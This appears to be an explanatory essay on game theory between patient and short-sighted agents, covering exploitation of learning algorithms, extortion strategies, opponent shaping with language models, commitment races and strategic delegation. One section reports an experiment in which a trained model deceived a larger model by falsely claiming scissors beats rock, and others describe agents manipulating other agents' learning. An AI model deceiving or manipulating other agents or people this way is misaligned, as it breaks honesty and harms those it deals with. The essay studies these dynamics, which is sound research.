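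Cooperation becomes possible if the short-run player moves first. The patient player can then match that move in the same round, so the short-run player gets 1 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and it cooperates. The patient player could now take 3 by defecting, but later partners would see this and defect, leaving it with 1 per round. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, it does at least as well by cooperating.

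A company that deals with short-sighted agents can't rely on the prospect of future business to motivate them, as it might with a human supplier. It therefore has reason to ask them to do their part first, and to pay or penalise them before the episode ends.

The patient player also loses something when it would like to be unpredictable. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a short-run opponent can take a safe payoff of 1 or trust the patient player. If it trusts, the patient player can share, which gives each of them 2, or grab, which gives the patient player 4 and the opponent 0. The opponent is willing to trust only if sharing is at least half likely. The patient player would like to toss a fair coin each time and average 3. (It can't settle for always sharing, because the opponent has a third option that becomes attractive when sharing is almost certain, and that leaves the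 patient player with nothing.)

If opponents see the patient player's actions but not the coin, the player can't average more than 2. It must be willing to share when the coin lands on sharing, although grabbing would give it 2 more in that round. Only a later penalty for grabbing can make it willing, and these penalties cancel what it gains from the rounds that give it 4. This holds however patient the player is, as long as it discounts future payoffs at all.

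Against a patient opponent, the rival wouldn't need to randomize. It could openly alternate between sharing and grabbing, sharing slightly more often, and average almost 3. The opponent would average a little over 1, which is better than the safe payoff. A short-sighted opponent would refuse to trust the rival whenever a grab was due.

The patient player can recover a payoff of 3 in two ways. It can let opponents check the coin afterwards, which a program might do by publishing its code and the random numbers it used. It can also benefit from a small doubt among opponents, of the kind Levine and Fudenberg relied on. If opponents think there is some chance the player is a type that always tosses a fair coin, its average payoff approaches 3 as its discount factor approaches 1.

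## Have learning algorithms and AI agents been exploited in this way?

The followers in reputation models give way because they reason about what kind of rival they face. Many programs that bid in auctions or set prices instead record how well each action has done and favour those that have done best. A patient rival can exploit these programs too, by controlling the results they record.

A short horizon explains only some of such a program's losses. An agent that counts only the present round can still make the best response to what its rival is doing, which earns it 1 per round in Chicken against a driver who always goes straight. If an agent earns much less than best responses would have earned, it is predicting badly, reasoning badly or conceding too much.

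### What a no-regret learner gives up

An algorithm's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the rival's moves unchanged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the rival does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that always playing the action with the best record doesn't guarantee this, because a rival that can predict the choice can make it fail every time. No-regret algorithms therefore choose partly at random. One of them, exponential weights, might double an action's weight each time the action pays 1, and pick actions with probabilities proportional to their weights.

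Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a strategic player who knows the learner's payoffs can average almost its Stackelberg payoff against such an algorithm. It does so by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, with a slight adjustment if the learner would otherwise be indifferent. In Chicken, this means A goes straight every time. Each crash adds 1 to B's regret, so a no-regret B must crash in a shrinking share of rounds. Under the bound Hartline gives for exponential weights, B would crash at most about 670 times in 10,000 rounds on average, and A's payoff would average at least 3.7 per round. The reputation model allowed only six crashes, but this B learns to yield without any suspicion about A or knowledge of A's payoffs.

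A strategic player can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg payoff. The table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues and lists the strategic player's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player can't average more than 0 by committing in advance. It gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, and the learner won't play Right unless the strategic player plays Top with probability at least one half. The strategic player's gains and losses in the Right column then cancel out at best.

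Suppose instead that the strategic player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that follows its record. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. So the learner keeps playing Left after the switch to Bottom, and loses 1 each round. About 50 rounds later, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn it 1 per round, but Middle's total doesn't climb back to 0 until the last round. The strategic player therefore gets 2 per round for about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

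The learner earns 0 overall. It has no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more, but best responding in every round would have earned it 550. An equally short-sighted agent that responded to its rival's last move would have switched to Middle almost immediately, so the learner's short horizon isn't the cause. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes losses of this kind to the memory built into these algorithms.

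Deng and colleagues also proved that the strategic player can't do better than its Stackelberg payoff if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has only two actions, as in Chicken. The same limit applies if the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret measures what the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner 450. Hartline explains that an algorithm designed to avoid swap regret keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, which shows within a few rounds that Middle is better, and the strategic player's plan fails.

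This protection can be slow to take effect. If one of the learner's actions is better than another by only 0.01, the learner may keep playing the worse one for a long time with very little regret, even if its choice makes a difference of 1 per round to its rival. Hartline adds that games with hidden information require a stronger guarantee. In a pricing game from 2018, a seller facing a buyer that chooses based on its past results can extract everything the purchases are worth to the buyer, which is more than an ordinary monopolist could.

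### Exploiting an opponent that trusts past frequencies

Fictitious play is an older learning method with a similar weakness. Each player assumes that its opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and makes the best response to that mix. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, give an example with the strategic player's payoff first:

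| | Opponent plays P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Down | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

The strategic player gets 6 if both players use fictitious play, because they settle on Up and P. It gets 7 if it always plays Down, because the opponent learns to play R. But if it repeats a cycle of one Up and five Downs, Q and R look equally good to the opponent. By assumption, the opponent then picks Q, and the strategic player averages 14.17.

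Vundurthy and colleagues describe this as beating the Stackelberg payoff, but the Stackelberg payoff they use assumes commitment to a single action. A player that could commit to a random mix would get the same 14.17. The opponent again loses because it predicts badly. If it noticed the cycle, it would play P against Up and R against Down and average 9.17 instead of 7.83, while the strategic player would average only 6.83.

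The plan also has no margin for error. An opponent that has seen slightly too few Ups will play R, which cuts the strategic player's average to 7.17. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that most commitments to a random mix are fragile in this way when followers see only a limited number of moves, unless the game is zero-sum. They suggest moving the mix slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. Playing Up a quarter of the time would still earn the strategic player 13.75. They also show that the strategic player could gain little more by misleading followers about its mix.

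### Short-sighted followers reveal what they want

A player has to know what its follower wants before it can work out its Stackelberg strategy. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for a product, but the seller knows only that the limit is between $0 and $100. If the buyer considers only today's deal, it will accept any price below $70 and refuse any price above it. The seller can offer $50, then $75, then $62.50, and will know the limit to within a dollar after seven offers.

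A far-sighted buyer may refuse $50, although it would gain $20 by accepting, so that the seller charges less in future. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study how a seller or other leader can still learn from such followers. Their solution is to wait before using what each response reveals. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the follower's discount factor is γ, a delay of D rounds limits what the follower can gain by misleading the leader to

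γᴰ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces this limit to about 0.05. With a factor of 0.5, a delay of only five rounds reduces it to about 0.06. So a leader can act much sooner on what it learns from a more short-sighted follower.

Bidding algorithms reveal their owners' preferences too. Hartline describes a method for working out how much advertisers value an advert, assuming their bids have little regret. Suppose a higher bid would have won one more auction in ten and raised the bidder's average payment by $0.20 per auction. A bidder with no regret about not bidding more must value an advert at $2 or less. Economists developed the method to study markets, but a rival with the same data could use it to set prices.

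In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier successes in learning a rival's preferences relied on one side not planning ahead. When both sides plan, a player that doesn't initially know the other's payoffs can't always reach its Stackelberg payoff. Either the better-informed player's moves reveal too little, or that player would change its behaviour if the less-informed player used what those moves revealed.

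A no-regret learner can hide its preferences as well. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a strategic player who has to discover the learner's payoffs during play has no strategy that leads every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome, although it can succeed against some types of learner. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that acts as if it had different payoffs and punishes its rival for approaching the Stackelberg strategy. The rival abandons that strategy even after receiving correct advice about the learner's payoffs. The learner still satisfies the no-regret condition, but it isn't short-sighted, because it gives up payoffs now to influence later rounds.

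Committing first can even be a weakness if the other side is more patient. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, consider a leader that makes its own best commitment given the preferences a follower reports. For example, a customer of an online platform could open many accounts, report different preferences from each, and see what the platform offers. Chen and colleagues prove that the follower can find its most profitable lie in a manageable number of trials, even if it initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs. In the worst case, the lie removes the whole advantage of moving first.

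### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player claim a fixed, larger share of the gains from cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1 if both defect, and cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose A's chance of cooperating in each round is 50% if B cooperated in the last round and 0% if B didn't, plus 30 percentage points if A itself cooperated in the last round. In the long run, A's average gain above 1 is three times B's, whatever B does.

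If B always cooperates, A averages 2.29 and B averages 1.43, whereas both soon get 1 if B always defects. B will therefore learn to cooperate if it adapts to its long-run results, though A gets most of the benefit.

Extortion works only on an opponent that looks a little way ahead, so it is not a danger to the most short-sighted agents. When B cooperates, it loses 1 immediately. A is then 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which is worth 1 to B, and the effect on the round after that is worth another 0.3. B therefore always defects if its horizon is 1 round, is indifferent at 2, and cooperates at 3 or more.

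A player that can commit to a whole program can demand even more from a patient opponent. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows how to construct programs that tell the follower what to play in each round and threaten to punish any departure. They put the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last. In a long prisoner's dilemma, a leader could defect in the first half while the follower cooperates, and then both cooperate in the second. The leader would average nearly 2.5, and the follower would do no worse than if both had defected throughout. A follower with a horizon of a few rounds would refuse, because the reward for cooperating at the start lies beyond that horizon.

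Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze replied to Press and Dyson in 2013 that such strategies do badly in evolving populations. Two players who both use A's rule end up defecting forever and get 1 each. In a population of extortioners, a rare player who always cooperates gets 1.43 per round, so such players would become more common. Extortioners also do poorly among players who copy their opponent's last move. Those players cooperate with one another and get 2, but when one of them meets an extortioner, both soon end up defecting.

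The reply shows that extortion is unlikely to take over a population whose members copy whichever strategy earns most. This is less reassuring if a single company extorts many identical agents that adapt only to their own results, because the company doesn't need its strategy to spread and never has to play against another extortioner.

### Programs that learn to shape their opponents

The strategies above require somebody to work out in advance how the opponent will adapt. In 2017 researchers introduced a method called LOLA, which builds this calculation into training. An ordinary learner improves its strategy against its opponent's present strategy, as if the opponent would stay the same. A LOLA agent predicts its opponent's next learning step and tries to do well after that step. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) puts the difference in symbols. If θ₁ and θ₂ are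 the two agents' settings and L₁ is the first agent's loss, an ordinary learner minimises L₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA minimises

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − Δθ₂(θ₁))

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on what the first agent does.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which introduced LOLA, tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up with −2 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents usually learned to copy each other's last move and got about −1. Against a set of other learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

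LOLA looks ahead only one learning step and requires knowledge of how its opponent learns. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner that won't try to shape LOLA's learning in return.

A later method, M-FOS, removes some of these limits. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*). The opponent learns between episodes and tries only to do well in the next one, while the shaper tries to maximise its total reward over many episodes. This recreates the contest between a patient player and a short-run player. M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it is hard to use with large models because it needs two linked agents, one to play and one to steer.

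Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, played episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after each episode to increase its reward within an episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total reward across them. Its input also included a running count of past outcomes, while its opponent's included only the last round. The table gives average payoffs per round after training, along with the payoff the opponent could have guaranteed itself.

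| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | What the opponent could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1, by always defecting |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0, by tossing a fair coin |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1, by always swerving |

Only the Chicken result is what we would expect from a short horizon. The shaper gets nearly 3, the payoff in this version for going straight when the other driver swerves, and the opponent gets the payoff of a best response to a rival that goes straight. Even opponents that initially went straight about three times in four ended up swerving, and the shaper averaged 2.95 against them. An ordinary learner given a count of past outcomes won 80% of runs, but it lost every run after the researchers changed the labels for its opponent's moves, so the extra information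 wasn't enough by itself.

In the other two games, the opponent did much worse than a competent short-sighted agent would. In the prisoner's dilemma, it almost always cooperated with a shaper that almost always defected, though it would have scored higher in every round by defecting. In matching pennies, it lost more heavily than Deng and colleagues' results allow for any no-regret learner in a long game. The shaper's longer horizon gave it a reason to look for weaknesses, but the opponent probably lost so much mainly because it was a small model that learned slowly and predictably.

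Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, two players each get 4 if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

### Gullible and agreeable models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested exploitation in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The players' combined payoff is highest when they are honest about their hands and give every coin to the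 player with the winning hand.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort and didn't allow to learn. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. They found a similar pattern with GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, but in only one training run.

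GPT-OSS could have avoided these losses without a longer horizon, since remembering the rules of rock-paper-scissors would have earned it more in the same round. The results don't show whether it believed the claim about the rules or went along with it despite recognising it was false. Piche and colleagues describe the model as too cooperative, which suggests agreeableness, but accepting a false claim about the rules looks more like weak reasoning.

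Agreeableness explains another result more clearly. The researchers trained some agents to maximise both players' combined reward and others to maximise only their own. Two cooperative agents averaged 49.9 each per round, but when a cooperative agent met a selfish one, the cooperative agent got 17.5 and the selfish agent got 50.6. Their total of 68.1 is still higher than the 55 that two selfish agents get, so the cooperative agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but the goal its designers gave it makes it easy to exploit.

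Making an agent selfish wasn't a good remedy either, since two selfish agents averaged only 27.5 each. The researchers therefore tried Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that teaches an agent to help its partner after good rounds and withhold help after bad ones. These agents averaged 41.6 with one another and 26.2 against selfish agents, which got 30.0. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A trained habit of retaliation can thus protect an agent over many rounds, even if the agent retaliates without thinking about later rounds. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed on the one other type of model the researchers tried.

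All the language models that lost in these experiments were small or running at low reasoning effort, so stronger models may be harder to exploit. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models' lead over classical strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma grew with the number of rounds. This is some evidence that language models aren't easy to exploit, but classical strategies follow fixed rules and don't search for a particular model's weaknesses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also used fixed opponents, in games where the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds.

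A more informative test would train an exploiter against a strong model and then change one thing at a time. If the model stopped losing when it had more time to reason, or when it had to state which hand wins before asking for coins, weak reasoning would be the likely cause. If it stopped losing when instructed to count only its own coins, it had probably been too agreeable. A short horizon would be the best explanation if the model already made the best response in every round and began to resist only when instructed to maximise its total over the whole game.

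## Is there still a race to commit if many agents are short-sighted?

*The Commitment Races problem* concerns agents that care about encounters years away and so hurry to commit before others do. When some agents are short-sighted, the outcome depends on which agents meet.

Suppose two drivers will play Chicken at step 20, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both swerve, 1 for a driver who swerves alone and 4 for the other, 0 each if they crash). Either driver can throw out the steering wheel at any step up to 18, which lowers that driver's payoff by 0.5. They can't see each other's cars until step 18, and two drivers who both keep their wheels will both swerve. A patient driver has a horizon of 50. A short-sighted driver has a constant horizon of 3, so it gives the game no weight until step 18.

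| Pairing | Who has reason to bind, and when | Chance of a crash | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted drivers | both, at step 18 | 6% | 2.5 each |
| One patient, one short-sighted | the patient driver, before step 18 | 0% | 3.5 and 1 |
| Two patient drivers | both, before step 18 | 18% | 1.9 each |

These figures are simple arithmetic and don't come from a published model. They assume that two drivers of the same kind use the same strategy.

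Two short-sighted drivers ignore each other until step 18, when each must choose without knowing what the other will do. If throwing out the steering wheel lowers a driver's payoff by 0.5, it is worthwhile only if the other driver is less than 25% likely to do the same. In the stable outcome, each therefore does it one time in four, and both do it and crash one time in sixteen. With a horizon of 2, they would never do it, because at step 18 the encounter would still be too far off for them to consider. A short horizon therefore ends the race to make commitments whose benefits come late, but agents may still race to make those whose benefits come soon.

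A patient driver that meets a short-sighted one has no competition to commit first. It throws out its wheel before step 18, and the short-sighted driver sees this and swerves.

Two patient drivers have reason to throw out their wheels before they can see each other. A driver who waits until step 18 gets 1 if the other has already thrown out its wheel, and averages 2.5 if not. A driver who acts early gets −0.5 if the other does too, and 3.5 if not. Acting early is better if the other driver is less than 40% likely to act early, so in the stable outcome each does so 40% of the time. They then crash three times as often as two short-sighted drivers.

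Short-sighted agents can make the remaining patient ones more aggressive. Suppose 90% of drivers are short-sighted and nobody can tell in advance which kind they will meet. The chance that a rival has already thrown out its wheel is at most 10%, so every patient driver should do so early. Only about 6% of encounters end in a crash, but two patient drivers always crash when they meet.

The crashes depend on commitments being impossible to undo. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two bargainers who both try to commit but can still back down, with a penalty that depends on what they demanded. In the model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. When the penalty for backing down is very high, the model predicts a single outcome, in which gains are divided by a standard formula called the Kalai solution. Two patient agents that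 know each other well may therefore avoid a clash, though Kokotajlo worried about AIs that bind themselves long before they meet.

### Owners can bind agents that wouldn't bind themselves

A short-sighted driver has no reason to throw out its wheel at step 1, but the driver's owner might have one. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means gaining an advantage over a rival by sending someone else to deal with them.

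Schelling described two ways this can work. An owner can give an agent instructions that are visibly hard to change. For example, a board of directors might authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and then be unable to meet again for several months. Alternatively, the agent can have its own incentives. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

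In Chicken, an owner could fine its driver 2 for swerving. The driver would then get 1 for swerving if the other driver also swerves and −1 if the other goes straight, compared with 4 and 0 for going straight. Going straight is better in both cases, even for a driver that counts only the present step. If the other driver knows about the fine, it swerves, and the owner gets 4 without collecting the fine. Only the owner has to look far enough ahead to include the encounter, as long as the fine is immediate.

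If the other owner does the same, the drivers crash. A meeting between two short-sighted agents with patient owners can therefore end the same way as one between two patient agents.

Owners don't always gain by making their agents more aggressive. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied competing firms whose owners write their managers' contracts. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards extra output by more than the profit it brings, because an eager manager makes the rival produce less. When firms with different products compete on price, owners reward extra output by less than the profit it brings.

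An owner may choose a short-sighted manager on purpose. Miettinen and Stenbacka (2018), in *Strategic short-termism*, modelled two firms whose customers face switching costs. A patient manager would cut prices sharply to win new customers, because those customers will bring profits for years. Owners do better with managers who discount the future more than the owners do, since this reduces price competition for new customers. So a rival can't infer from an agent's short horizon that its owner is short-sighted too.

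The owner of an AI agent could give it fixed instructions, set its rewards or pick a model with a known character. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives some evidence that models differ in character. It describes an experiment with models from 2024 in which groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while groups of Gemini models often cooperated less than 60% of the time. An owner who relied on such differences would need its rival to know about them.

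Delegation can also hold the owner to a plan. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people in behavioural experiments who had an autonomous agent play a game for them couldn't change course mid-game, which reduced the effect of their emotional reactions to other players.

### Users who mislead their own agents

An owner can commit an agent without its rival seeing any contract. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who use no-regret learning algorithms to play repeated games for them. Each user reports goals or costs to their own algorithm, and the algorithms then play against each other. Users can often do better by misreporting this information than by telling the truth.

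In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. With the numbers scaled up to dollars, the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the firms sell between them, and each unit costs $50 to make.

| What the firms tell their algorithms | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a cost of $50 | $278 | $278 |
| A reports $37.50, B reports $50 | $313 | $156 |
| Both report $40 | $200 | $200 |

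When A reports a lower cost, its algorithm produces more than A's true cost justifies. This would reduce A's profit if nothing else changed. But B's algorithm learns from experience to produce less, which raises the price again and leaves A better off. This works even if B never sees A's report, because B's algorithm responds to how much A produces.

B has the same incentive to understate its cost. The stable outcome is for both to report $40, which leaves each with 28% less profit than if both had been honest. The contest is between the algorithms' owners. Neither algorithm was trying to influence the other, so making them more short-sighted wouldn't remove the problem.

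Kolumbus and Nisan found that the effect of misreporting varies by game. In some production games, the firm with lower costs can raise its profit by understating them enough to drive the other out of the market. In a game where one player has an action that is always best for it, misreporting can leave both players better off. In games like matching pennies, either player can gain by being the only one to misreport, but when both choose their reports strategically, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

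The incentive to misreport also depends on the auction's rules. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves should bid what the item is worth to them, but people who bid through learning algorithms can gain by misreporting that value to the algorithm. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, users of these algorithms do best by reporting the value truthfully.

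These results describe the long-run behaviour of simple learning algorithms. An owner who wanted to use the tactic with a language model would have to predict how the rival's agent would respond. A report is also a weaker commitment than throwing away a steering wheel, because it is easier to reverse. If B notices that A's algorithm is producing too much, B can lower its own reported cost, so A can't count on keeping the $313.

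### Refusing unfair demands at random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races arise only between agents that behave foolishly when they face a committed rival. In his example, two players can split $10 but get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to an unfair demand earlier doesn't help the other player, because he would accept it with the same probability no matter when the commitment was made.

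This policy requires an agent to do something that hurts it at the time. Once a rival has demanded $6, refusing loses the agent $4. A causal reasoner that counts only the present round would therefore always accept, and a rival that knows this would demand nearly the whole $10.

An agent that cared about its reputation could have a reason to refuse. Suppose one outright refusal would win it $5 instead of $4 in every later round. It would give up $4 now for an extra $1 per round, so it would need a horizon of at least 6 rounds, including the current one, to come out ahead. An updateless agent refuses even with a short horizon, because a rival that foresaw its policy of refusing would have made a fairer demand, which would have benefited the agent in the same round. If an agent has neither reason to refuse, its owner would have to impose the policy.

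Short-sighted agents are easier to deal with when they are the ones making demands. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that refusing unfair demands prevents conflict only if other agents adopt compatible policies or make the best response to yours. A short-sighted agent that understands your policy makes the best response. It expects less than $5 from demanding $6, so it asks for $5.

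A patient agent may instead reason that many agents will give in to an unconditional demand, and deliberately avoid taking anyone else's policy into account. DiGiovanni notes that someone who commits to fair splits is also refusing to adjust to the other side, so they can't be confident that the other side will adjust to them. If two updateless agents both ignore what they could learn about each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken in which neither sees the other's move. Each has reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve, and their expectations may conflict.

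Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach a deal. Suppose one agent thinks that 100 each is fair. If the other disagrees, the first can offer to take 98 and give the other 99, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other agent makes similar offers from its own starting point until they meet. An agent gains nothing by holding out for concessions, because each concession leaves it slightly worse off too.

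A short-sighted agent could take part in the procedure if the offers all came within its horizon. But DiGiovanni describes an AI that refuses to take part because it expects its rival to back down in an ordinary confrontation. If the AI agreed, the rival would no longer fear a damaging fight and might demand more. The rival could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the AI had refused, which is harder to verify than most promises.

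### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, argues that superintelligent AIs wouldn't need to hurry to commit. An AI can think about its commitment for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. It should then choose a fair demand and a penalty that rises gradually the more the two demands conflict.

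In the post's example, two AIs each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so a small disagreement does limited damage. But the damage grows quickly as the demands rise. If both used the same rule and demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if both demanded two thirds, neither would get anything.

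The post also considers an agent that makes a demand and can't be negotiated with, like a rock with an ultimatum attached. It argues that more intelligent beings must have created any such agent that has real power, so the other agents are dealing with its creators. Similarly, anyone facing a short-sighted agent whose owner fines it for yielding is dealing with the owner. Refusing the demand can't change what the agent does, but the owner might not have imposed the fine if they had expected others to refuse.

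The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI might add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. Yielding would avoid a fight without encouraging anyone who learned of the exception to become a rock. But if enough AIs reasoned this way, becoming a rock would be a winning strategy after all. The author now thinks that commitment races may remain a serious problem, but that graded penalties could stop small disagreements from escalating.

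The plan requires each side to prepare before it looks at the other, but a short-sighted agent has no reason to prepare until the encounter falls within its horizon. By then, a patient rival's commitment may already be visible. The short-sighted agent also has to carry out penalties that bring it no benefit once the demands are known. So it would need to be updateless, or its owner would have to make the commitment for it.

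### Why not leave the problem to later AIs?

If later AIs will be better at bargaining, people could leave the problem to them. Kokotajlo thinks truly rational agents would probably handle commitment races well, but he isn't confident that the first powerful AIs will be that rational. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think this justifies waiting.

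An AI may gain enough power to enter high-stakes bargaining before it becomes very good at bargaining, since being good at other tasks doesn't guarantee that it will bargain well. Better technology may help two agents that merely fail to coordinate on an outcome they both prefer. But in Chicken the agents want different outcomes, and more capable agents may just pursue them more effectively. Agents that have learned from different opponents may also disagree about which tactics work.

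Another reason is that making a commitment credible takes time. An AI that promises to bargain peacefully may need ways for others to inspect it, and these have to exist before any dispute. People could also build bad decisions about commitments into early AIs, which might then be unable to undo them.

Short-sighted AIs strengthen the case for acting early. An AI that cares only about its current job has no reason to work on inspection tools that will prevent a conflict next year. It may do the work if its developers reward it now, but they must first recognise the need. And developers can still give a short-sighted AI a dangerous instruction.

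### Making commitments wait

Another proposal would have agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker could withdraw it until then.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the game, and Bob throws out his a second later, before noticing hers. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Here, each submits a sealed decision about whether to withdraw before the minute is up and reveals it after the deadline, and the system checks that the revealed decision matches the sealed one. Because Bob registered second, the system lets him make his decision depend on Alice's. He can withdraw if she doesn't, so she goes straight and he swerves.

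Sealing the decision prevents a new race to announce a final decision first. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent that reveals it to a rival takes that risk. The delay also gives both sides time to find a better deal. For example, Bob might offer to stop his car, admit defeat publicly and pay Alice a little if she stops too.

A long enough delay removes a short-sighted agent's reason to commit. Such an agent binds itself only if it gains more than it loses within its horizon. If a commitment takes T steps to become binding, the other side can't respond to it as binding until at least T + 1 steps from now. An agent with a horizon of T + 1 or less gives that response no weight, however large the gain. For example, suppose a seller with a horizon of 3 can spend 0.5 on a price lock. With no delay, the seller gains 1 at the next step. With a delay of two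 steps, it counts only the loss of 0.5 and declines. If its horizon stays constant, it will decline later too, because the gain from a new lock will always be just as far away.

The result is weaker for an agent that discounts steeply but has no cut-off. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a delay of five steps, a gain counts for 1/64 of its size. The seller would still spend 0.5 if it expected to gain more than 32.

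Suppose a driver in the encounter at step 20 has to register five steps before its commitment becomes binding. Two short-sighted drivers never register, so both swerve and each gets 3 instead of averaging 2.5. Two patient drivers may both register, but the second can withdraw after learning it was second. The second driver might still go straight to build a reputation for ruthlessness, which a short-sighted driver has no reason to want.

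The delay doesn't help a short-sighted driver who meets a patient one, because the patient driver registers early and still gets its way. The delay may even hurt short-sighted agents, because they can no longer respond to a patient rival with a quick commitment of their own. They would also lose quick contracts of the kind that helped language models cooperate in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, unless the rules exempted agreements both sides had accepted.

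The rules work only if agents can't easily commit elsewhere. The proposal describes preventing this as the hardest part, and suggests that agents might stay with the system because everyone else uses it, or because others penalise those who leave. But some commitments would be hard to detect. For example, a firm can give its own pricing algorithm a false cost without registering anything, and its rival's algorithm will still learn to give way.
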